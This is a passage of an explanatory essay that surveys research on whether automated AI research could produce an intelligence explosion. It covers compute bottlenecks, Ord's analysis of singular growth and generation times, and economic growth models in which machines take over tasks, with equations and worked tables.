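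The second answer is weaker than it looks, because a company's progress depends on how many such experiments it can run itself. A company that spends a hundred times as much on training can also spend a hundred times as much on experiments. OpenAI is estimated to use nine times as much computing power for other research as for final training runs, which suggests that the leading companies have not been short of experiments.

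The first answer depends on whether AI can keep getting better at learning from small tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many. That speeds up research but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion as long as the fraction stays at a thousandth. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to learn as much from tests at a ten-thousandth of full size, then a hundred-thousandth, and so on.

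Finally, Davidson finds the ceilings implied by the economic estimates hard to believe. He considers a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers, who disagree widely. The five interviewees estimated that 900 times the labour would make progress two to 20 times faster. Applied to software alone, with labour and computing power weighted equally, those estimates would correspond to values of ρ from −1 to about −0.07, nearly the whole range in dispute.

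Davidson's overall estimate is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. He expects a shortage of computing power to have little effect early in an explosion but a large effect after several orders of magnitude of progress. The table above suggests that the early effect would not be negligible, because with a thousand times as much labour, research is three times slower at a ρ of −0.2 than at zero.

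### Improvements that need large computers

Whether small tests can replace large ones depends on the kind of improvements researchers are looking for. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, removed its modern features one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features made a difference of less than twofold. Even with a generous allowance for improvements they could not test, the total reduction was less than 100-fold.

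Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes alongside LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the two curves to the typical training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gap between the LSTM and an early transformer. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 when they learned to increase training data in step with model size, which also helps more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total 3,360-fold gain, and smaller improvements account for the rest.

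Such gains can come partly from buying more chips, even when they look like a steady stream of inventions. Suppose developers keep using one improved type of transformer and train it with more computing power each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but would not rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

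This weakens any forecast that assumes software progress would continue at its past pace on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson had already allowed for the problem with evidence from computer vision, where efficiency doubled every nine months by one measure but every 16 months when researchers tracked a fixed level of ability. Because of that comparison, he and Houlden cut r from 3 to 1.7 in their calculation, multiplying it by about 0.56.

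The language-model figures suggest cutting r by at least as much. At small scale, efficiency improved by at most about 1.5-fold a year. If it improved 2.1-fold a year at the largest scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies, r should be multiplied by 0.55. If it improved 2.5-fold, as in the earlier estimate, the multiplier is 0.44, and Davidson and Houlden's final r falls from 1.2 to about 0.94, just below the threshold.

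Researchers who can run only small experiments might also discard an algorithm as important as the transformer, because an algorithm that helps mainly in large training runs may look mediocre in a small one, or even make the results worse. Josephson considers this a crux of the debate, and it is a reason to doubt that AI researchers could make do with ever smaller experiments.

The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extending a curve over several orders of magnitude. The study also ends in 2023 and covers only the main stage of training, so it leaves out models that reason at length before answering. By one estimate, that advance is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

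Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, but suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. This is plausible and would keep a software explosion possible, but past progress would then be a poor guide to the explosion's speed, because the leading companies have never had to do research that way.

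### Paying for more chips

In practice, companies keep adding chips. If experiments remain the bottleneck while computing power grows at a steady rate, software progress also settles at a steady rate, equal to r times the growth rate of the computing power used for experiments. Progress then doesn't explode, and it slows whenever growth in computing power slows.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this relationship to forecast AI's "time horizon". This measure, developed by the research organisation METR, is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's computing power for research and training also grew exponentially. In the paper's model the two growth rates are proportional, so halving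 the growth rate of computing power halves that of the time horizon. As a check, the paper compares models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families.

They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows after about 2028. On those projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80 per cent of the time would be delayed by seven years.

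These dates assume that computing power is the only input that matters to research, which rules out a software explosion from the start. They show how much a slowdown in computing growth would delay progress if the sceptics are right about the bottleneck. They also already look too late, since METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Unless computing power for research has also been growing about twice as fast as before, its growth is no longer strictly proportional to the growth in time horizons.

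Growth in spending is likely to slow at some point, because the recent pace can't continue for long. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, while computing power grew by more than 200 per cent. On those figures, roughly four-fifths of the growth in computing power came from higher spending and the rest from cheaper computing.

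The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million, with training compute growing fivefold a year. Five more years of that growth would raise the cost of a single run to about $400 billion, assuming a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two and a half years.

According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investments in 2025, and forecasters expect them to spend about twice that in 2026. They risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. If their spending kept doubling every year, it would exceed the present annual output of the United States economy, about $30 trillion, by 2032.

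*Running out of GDP*, by the economist Basil Halperin, argues that productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for continued growth in AI research, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite it as forthcoming. Local opposition is another obstacle. They cite a count by The Economist of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

AI companies could postpone a shortage of computing power if better AI earned them enough to buy the next round of chips, which would require AI to raise output across much of the economy. Otherwise, further progress will have to come mainly from software, and researchers will no longer be able to count on larger computers to test their ideas.

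## Could we tell from measurements whether growth will run away?

Suppose an AI company's software improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Most models of automated research use the equation dA/dt = kA^p, in which a rising percentage growth rate makes A, the level of the software, infinite at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord argues that this infinity comes from the choice of equation and not from the data. The growth rate can keep rising forever without A becoming infinite at any finite date, and a few months of measurements can't show which kind of growth is under way.

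### Speeding up forever

The simplest example is

dA/dt = kA log A

If the right-hand side were kA², the percentage growth rate would double every time A doubled. With A log A, each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about seven months, the third five and the fourth just under four. Ten doublings take about three and a half years, a thousand take about ten years, and a million take about 20. The doubling times keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. This is double exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. With A² and the same first doubling, A would become infinite after two years.

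Ord gives a general test. For any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains, from the starting level A₀ upwards, gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) stays positive for every A above the starting value. If f(A) is A², the total starting from A = 1 is 1. If f(A) is A or A log A, the total is infinite.

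Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already explored this border with a computer algebra program. Suppose A starts out growing at a rate that, if it held, would multiply A by about 2.7 in a year. If growth is proportional to A squared, A becomes infinite after one year. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, this takes ten years, and with 1.01 it takes a hundred, but any exponent above 1 makes A infinite in a finite time. When Moravec made growth proportional to A times (1 + log A) instead of a power of A, A no longer became infinite in a finite time. Squaring the factor 1 + log A made it do so again.

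Ord found that in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil had called growth proportional to A log A, which has no singularity, more plausible than growth proportional to a power of A above 1. Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge, and he thought the long-run data already showed double exponential growth. He and Ord give the same justification for the equation. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises slowly with that number, in proportion to its logarithm, then total progress is proportional to A log A.

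*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that the economist William Nordhaus's tests for a coming singularity also do not distinguish growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that never does.

Ord concedes that A log A occupies a narrow zone, and growth could easily drop out of it if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work. He would consider it a minor case, except that the equations also leave out how long each round of improvement takes.

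### How long each round takes

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, and every gain in efficiency immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, what an AI system builds can't contribute until it is finished. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. The steps in AI research may last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

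If every round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the improvements are. For example, suppose each round takes a month and raises A to A + A². Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3 million and then about 11 trillion after six months, but it never becomes infinite. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A² with time in months, A becomes infinite after one month.

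Singular growth is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Writing T for the length of a round and ΔA for the gain it brings, Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when

- the sum of all the T's is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and
- the sum of all the ΔA's is infinite, so that the gains have no upper limit.

The second condition is easy to meet, since adding 1 in every round is enough. The first is much harder, and no gain, however large, can make up for failing it.

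Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of a model by Solomonoff. It uses the numbers from Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario, in which computer speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months and so on, becoming infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth takes a month instead of about three weeks, and every later doubling also takes a month.

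| Rise in speed | No minimum | Minimum of one month per round |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 46.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 1,000-fold | a day and a half before 48 months | 51.5 months |
| Million-fold | two minutes before 48 months | 61.5 months |
| Billion-fold | a tenth of a second before 48 months | 71.5 months |
| Infinite | 48 months | never |

With the minimum, growth stops accelerating after the sixth round and becomes exponential, with speed doubling every month. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast.

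Solomonoff's own equations from 1985 link the size of a partly artificial community of computer scientists to the computing power that a dollar buys. Once the machines match the human community, the halving time for computing costs falls from four years to two, and keeps falling as people buy more machines. The community becomes infinite after about 4.5 to 21.5 years, depending on how much they spend. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations break down near that date, but still expected the community to grow at least 100-fold first. In the equations, it reaches that size only about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so this more modest forecast also requires the equations to hold almost until then.

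Moravec had asked how quickly the rounds must shorten to produce a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he first assumed that computing power grows exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge, an assumption he called "surely too optimistic". The singularity remained when he assumed that power grew only as the square of knowledge, but disappeared when power was merely proportional to knowledge. The same difference appears in a series of rounds where the first generation of machines takes two years. If later generations are 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on times as fast as the first, speed never becomes infinite, although a million generations fit into 29 years. If they are 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on times as fast, speed becomes infinite after about 3.3 years. Ord shows that the exact threshold for how fast the rounds must shorten is given by the same string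 of nested logarithms that Moravec later found for dA/dt.

Doubling times can't show whether growth could be singular, because they combine the length of a round with the size of its gain. In the example of A + A², the doubling time shrinks towards zero while every round still takes a month. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but a forecaster has to know the generation time, the length of each round, to tell whether growth could be singular.

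### What is going to infinity?

The result also depends on what A measures. Progress in chess, for example, is roughly linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning. Ord sees the same ambiguity in every overall measure of AI. Growth that is doubly exponential on one scale is exponential on the logarithm of that scale and linear on the logarithm of the logarithm. A company and its regulator could measure the same systems on different scales and disagree about whether progress was accelerating, without either making a mistake.

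Singular growth is less sensitive to this choice, because when a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Someone looking only for a singularity therefore doesn't have to choose between odds and Elo points.

The choice of scale does matter when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose a system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The number of tasks per failure is 10 at first, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. Over the same period, the success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent. Physicists met a similar problem with black holes, where early equations had singularities at the edge and at the centre. They took decades to establish that only the one at the edge was a product of the coordinates.

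METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the count of tasks between failures. In Ord's view, an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in the test, however long the task. The system might still be poor at learning from experience or at having original ideas, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power. A longer time horizon also wouldn't necessarily shorten the generation time, because it measures how long a system can work, not how fast.

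Even the efficiency of AI software, the quantity used in most models of a software explosion, may have this problem. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would be enough in fields where programs can't check the answers. An explosion in efficiency could end with AI still worse than people at some kinds of work.

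### What a few months of data can show

Ord gives a formula that continues the pattern of the company whose growth rates were 10, 20 and 30 per cent, A = e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Under this formula, A never reaches infinity. But suppose a forecaster measures how strongly the growth rate has been rising with A, and uses the result to set p in dA/dt = kA^p.

| Time of measurement | Rise in A so far | Measured p | Infinity forecast in |
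|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6-fold | 2.1 | another 3 months |
| 6 months | 6-fold | 1.28 | another 6 months |
| 12 months | 1,340-fold | 1.07 | another 12 months |

Every measurement in the table is accurate and every p is above 1, yet each forecast of infinity is wrong. The forecast date moves from month 6 to month 12 and then to month 24, getting two months later for every month that passes.

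A forecaster could just as easily rule out runaway growth by mistake. Returns could be poor over the first thousandfold improvement, so that each doubling took longer than the last, and then rise when researchers found a better way to train models. The slow stretch would add only a finite time, so growth could still be singular. Whether it is singular depends on f(A) at every level of A, including levels that no system has reached. A measured p therefore can't confirm or rule out runaway growth unless the forecaster assumes the shape of the curve.

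Ord still counts a p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against. He also suggests watching how p changes. In the table, p falls from 2.1 to 1.07, and an alert forecaster would take this as a sign that the simple equation did not fit.

Even if the simple equation were exactly right, the data might not be good enough to tell whether growth will run away. The next table compares three values of p when the first doubling takes three months. If β is 0.5, the outer columns correspond to returns to software research, r, of 0.9 and 1.1.

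| Rise in A | p = 0.95 | p = 1 | p = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 12.7 months | 12 months | 11.4 months |
| 1,000-fold | 35 months | 30 months | 26 months |
| Million-fold | 7 years | 5 years | 3.7 years |
| Infinite | never | never | 7.3 years |

After a year, the outer cases reach a 16-fold rise little more than five weeks apart. Nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to detect that difference. Davidson and Houlden's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, is many times wider than the gap between these columns. Their central estimate of 1.2 is close to the threshold, so an error much smaller than the ones they allow for could reverse the forecast of whether growth accelerates.

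The table also suggests that the sign of p − 1 is a poor basis for policy. A company at p = 0.95 would improve its software a thousandfold in under three years, and one at p = 1.05 would do so only nine months sooner.

### An explosion in four phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. A feedback loop that requires a new method of printing chips takes decades, and one that requires the main training of a model takes months. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions. But that software is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model stays the same. The forum post *beliefs and position mid 2026* similarly argues that, without new breakthroughs, language models will acquire deep new skills at the pace of model releases, over weeks or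 months, even though they generate text about a hundred times as fast as people.

If each round multiplies A by about the same factor, Ord finds the following sequence plausible:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
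4. A approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

A model with a singularity could describe the second phase well. Suppose each round doubles A and takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first round takes a year, A becomes infinite in the model after ten years. If no round can actually take less than a month, the model is accurate for the first 9.2 years, while A rises 17 million-fold, and wrong after that. Someone who saw only the first three phases might describe them as a jump between two of Hanson's growth modes.

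The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence. Progress might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or when the training data contain nothing more to learn about some skill. It might also stop because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. Different explosions could end at different levels, so it is risky to assume that the resulting AI will be perfectly rational or know almost everything.

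### Does it matter that the infinity goes away?

A modeller can reply that nobody was forecasting infinite growth. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress fits into a year before the process runs out. They give a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' worth, which doesn't require a singularity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly says that a break with Moore's law need not mean growth that "literally" goes to infinity.

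The reply is a good one with regard to danger. In the example with a one-month minimum, the minimum delays a thousandfold improvement by three and a half months out of more than four years. A singularity can also be undramatic. Ord compares two loops to show how sharp his theorem is. The first has rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, each of which multiplies A by 2^A. It is not singular, because the rounds shorten slightly too slowly. The second is singular because its rounds shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, even though each adds only 1/n to A. Starting from 1, the first loop takes A to a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second takes 50 years to add 69 and becomes infinite after about 100 years. For anyone worried about losing control of AI, the first loop is much more frightening, even though it is not singular.

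Ord thinks self-improvement "probably won't ignite" an intelligence explosion, with some stress on the "probably", according to a summary of his July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. But he does not claim that growth without a singularity would be safe. If AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

The criticism does count against forecasts that use the date of infinity as a summary of speed. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written more than a year before Ord's paper, Davidson examined one source of delay, the months it takes to train each new model. He first assumed that software must double five times before its pace of improvement doubles, which corresponds to a p of 1.2. To double the pace of the whole cycle,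 developers must also use one doubling of efficiency to halve the training time. The number of doublings rises from five to six, p falls to about 1.17, and acceleration takes only 20 per cent longer.

Davidson then built a spreadsheet model in which the first AI able to do all the research takes 100 days to train. In one run, software reached infinity in about five months without retraining and about 16 months with it. When the first training run took 30 days, retraining only doubled the time. The calculation with six doublings gives a smaller delay because it assumes that companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over. Davidson notes that real progress would meet some other limit before infinity, but the initial generation time still changes his answer by a factor of two or three, and a company can measure it directly.

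He also assumes that developers can keep shortening the runs by spreading the work over more chips, and says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. Ord's argument is relevant to this assumption because Ord expects training times to reach a minimum that no further improvement can reduce.

None of the modellers seems to have published a direct reply to Ord, but there is little sign of a quarrel. He thanks Davidson for discussions, and Forethought, where Davidson works, republished Ord's paper in late August. Eleven days later, Forethought published *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which takes the modellers' side of a closely related question. Today's models understand transformers well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When an AI invents a successor to the transformer, no such material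 will exist, so the AI may use its own invention less well. Training data will also become harder to improve once it surpasses what human experts can produce. The article accepts that these problems would slow every step, perhaps by 50 per cent, but argues that each step could still be shorter than the last.

That is correct for a delay proportional to the length of the round. In Solomonoff's example, rounds of 3, 1½, ¾ years and so on add up to six years instead of four, and the speed still becomes infinite. A fixed delay, however, takes up a growing share of each round until the rounds stop getting shorter. The disagreement is therefore about which delays shrink as AI improves. Writing code and analysing results should take less time with faster researchers. Training runs might also get shorter, up to a point, but some experiments must last as long as the process they test.

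Ord wants governments to consider requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and the reinforcement learning that follows. These figures would show how fast the loop runs, and a series of them would show whether it was still getting faster. That would be more useful to a forecaster than another estimate of p from a few noisy doublings, although it would not show whether growth could become infinite. The minimum generation time will also depend on which loop drives progress. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) ranks software as the loop with the shortest delays and chip production as the one with the longest, because chip production requires new factories.

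## How fast could the whole economy grow?

AI capability and economic output could each explode without the other. An AI company's software might improve a thousandfold in a year while builders and nurses work at their usual pace. Or output might start doubling every year or two because of machines that are no smarter than people and improve at a steady rate, a case Hanson modelled in the late 1990s.

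### Machines that take over jobs

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson tries to explain how machines could raise wages for a long time and then push them down. The jobs in his model complement one another, so a computer that does one job well makes the people in all the other jobs more valuable. Within a single job, though, a computer can replace a person. Hanson announced a first version of the model in September 1998, under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*.

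While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs they are best at, and wages rise with output. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs. Once they do most jobs, the workforce can grow as fast as investors buy machines, rather than at the rate of human population growth. Wages can then fall as quickly as computer prices, although people who own machines may still get richer.

In the simplest version, output grows at a rate of

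g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

- a is the improvement in general technology, which Hanson sets at 1 per cent a year.
- h is the growth of the human population, at 1.5 per cent a year.
- c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson assumes that their price halves every two years.
- α, β and γ are the elasticities of output with respect to human labour (0.25), ordinary capital (0.5) and computers (0.02).

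When machines can do every job, the 0.25 weight on human labour shifts to computers. The αh term disappears, γ rises from 0.02 to 0.27, and growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year.

| Case | Doubling time of world product |
|---|---|
| No machine intelligence | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 18 months |
| The same, with all three elasticities a fifth higher | under 6 months |
| People keep a fifth of labour's 0.25 | 27 months |

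People might keep some jobs because customers prefer a human waiter or nurse, for example.

Nearly all of the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If the price halved every four years instead of every two, an economy with machine workers would double in about 2.8 years instead of 1.5. If the price stopped falling, the formula would give growth of 4.3 per cent, the same as without machine intelligence. This dependence is a weakness in the forecast, because a machine that lays bricks also needs motors, batteries and steel, which have never become cheaper as quickly as computing.

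Hanson calls the estimates conservative because this version of the model assumes that faster economic growth doesn't speed up technological progress. In another version, technology improves with production experience, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months when machines take over less than 4 per cent of labour's share. If they take over very slightly more, growth accelerates without limit. But Hanson also assumes that investors can build any machine instantly and that machines never wear out, which makes growth too fast.

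Hanson argued that such growth rates were not absurd, pointing out that his early work on growth modes had predicted that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. The growth figures show no such change. The model itself does not predict a date, because machines replace human workers whenever they become cheap enough.

### Machines that build machines

Hanson's model has diminishing returns, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Without them, falling prices are unnecessary. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review a series of models in which AI can do essentially all work. The simplest is

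Y = AK

where K is the number of machines and A is how many machines each one can build in a year. Even if A never changes, the machines multiply exponentially. If A rises too, they might double in number in the first year and triple in the second. With A rising at a steady percentage rate, output grows double-exponentially, so growth keeps speeding up but is not singular.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating only research might not, because ideas get harder to find and some steps in research take time. Most writing about an intelligence explosion instead treats research as the part that matters.

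Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, according to a later summary by Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Machines take the place of people in Kremer's loop, so more machines do more research, and better technology lets the machines multiply faster.

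Land and minerals might still limit growth, because machines can't make more of them. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5 per cent of income today. In their model with a fixed resource, output grows at

g = a / w

where a is the growth rate of technology and w is the share of income that goes to whatever can't multiply. Today that is mostly labour, with a share of about two-thirds, so output grows 1.5 times as fast as technology. If machines replaced labour and only a 5 per cent share for land remained, output would grow 20 times as fast as technology. An economy that grows at 2 per cent a year now would grow at about 27 per cent and double roughly every two and a half years.

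Technology improves at a constant rate in that calculation. If machines also did the research, and a constant share of output paid for it, Jones's research equation would give singular growth whenever r, the returns to research, was above w. The threshold would be 0.05, instead of the 1 that a software explosion needs. Estimates of r for the American economy are around 0.3. That is far too low for research to accelerate on a fixed stock of machines, but easily high enough if the machines can multiply. An economic explosion therefore needs much lower returns to research than a software explosion, but it also needs machines that can do physical work, including all the work of making more machines.

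It would also be slower to start. If a set of robots, mines and factories needed five years to build a copy of itself, output could double only about every five years at first, however clever the robots were. And it would have to end. According to Trammell and Korinek, humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, about 12 doublings would use up all that sunlight. At Hanson's doubling time of 18 months, that would take 18 years.

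Trammell and Korinek add an argument for expecting such an economy eventually. If it is possible to build machines that do all human work, however expensive they are, rising wages will one day make them worth buying. The argument doesn't predict when this will happen, and it fails if there are tasks that no machine can do.

### One task becomes free

A furniture workshop has two tasks, designing and building. Design accounts for a third of its costs and building for two-thirds. The two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (a ρ of −1), so the workshop's output Y is given by

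1/Y = (1/3)/X + (2/3)/Z

where X is the amount of design work and Z the amount of building work. Both start at 1, which makes Y equal to 1. Then AI takes over design. If it does ten times as much design work at no cost, output rises by 43 per cent. A hundred times as much raises it by 49 per cent, and an infinite amount by 50 per cent. The workshop has all the designs it could want, but no more people to build the furniture.

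Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the gain when some tasks become free and unlimited while the rest stay as they are:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending that used to go to the free tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
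|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 per cent of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all labour (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| 95 per cent of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the middle row to represent AI that does all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. At their preferred σ of 0.3, the equivalent of unlimited free office workers produces a one-off gain of 19 per cent.

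That figure leaves out what the displaced workers do next. Suppose that cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each account for a third of the economy, and that everyone who loses a cognitive job moves to a physical one and does it equally well. Physical labour then doubles, and output rises by 48 per cent instead of 19. The difference is much larger if people do all the work at first and machines then take over 95 per cent of it at no cost. With a σ of 0.3, output would rise 72-fold if everyone moved to the remaining 5 per cent, compared with 3.6-fold if the displaced workers did nothing. The remaining tasks still limit output, but the limit rises as more people work on them.

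The same reasoning explains how automation can continue for generations without speeding up growth. If σ is 0.5 and all workers move to the remaining tasks, halving the number of those tasks quadruples output. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, output grows at a steady 2 per cent. Machines would have to take over about 10 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, including those hardest to automate, for output to grow by 20 per cent a year.

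### How much do weak links slow growth?

Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The idea comes from another paper by Kremer, partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold had made a rubber seal brittle. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) uses it to explain why American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert even if the computer can invert it almost instantly.

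Jones thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that it may have taken all those inventions just to keep growth steady at 2 per cent, in which case AI might only keep it there for a while longer.

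Jones and Tonetti turn the argument into a forecast. In their model, automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation, but tasks are complements with a σ of 0.3. They estimate that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in the American economy in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They run the model forward in two versions that differ in how quickly machines improve.

| | Machines improve as in the private sector as a whole | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
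|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines, compared with people | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | more than 6% a year by 2030 |
| Infinite income | not for at least 75 years, if ever | around 2060 |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth stayed at its present rate. Growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or 3 per cent of tasks will always need people, so even someone with perfect GDP statistics up to 2100 couldn't tell which was coming. After that, growth explodes if machines will eventually do every task, and falls towards half a per cent a year if some tasks will always need people.

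The faster version does not fit the data, because American output per person is not growing at 4.2 per cent a year. The slower version depends on a figure that is difficult to measure, the number of tasks machines took over in each period. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' estimated advantage over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 in the private sector, and from 9.5 to 2.0 in the computer industry.

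Critics mostly accept the idea of weak links but dispute how long they will last. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but predicts at least 30 per cent by then, on the grounds that automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

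The critics have a point about the calibration. Past machines each did a narrow set of tasks, so engineers had to automate the economy one task at a time. A system that could learn any job from instructions would remove many weak links at once, and the pace of automation since 1950 would be a poor guide to how fast that would happen. But this argument is about what AI will be able to do and when, and it is no reason to think that an economy in which people still do some tasks could grow explosively for long.

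Economists disagree widely even about the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and estimated 0.7 points.

### Feedback loops that are too weak on their own

Growth could also accelerate because several feedback loops reinforce one another. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish technological loops, in which better AI finds better algorithms, from economic loops, in which better AI raises output and the extra output funds more chips and data. They take the general condition for acceleration from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

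The condition uses a grid of elasticities covering everything that accumulates, such as software, chips and data. Each entry is the percentage by which 1 per cent more of one thing raises the yearly addition to another. Here is an invented example with two of them:

| | Yearly gain in software rises by | Yearly gain in chips rises by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more software | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 1% more chips | 0.5% | 0.6% |

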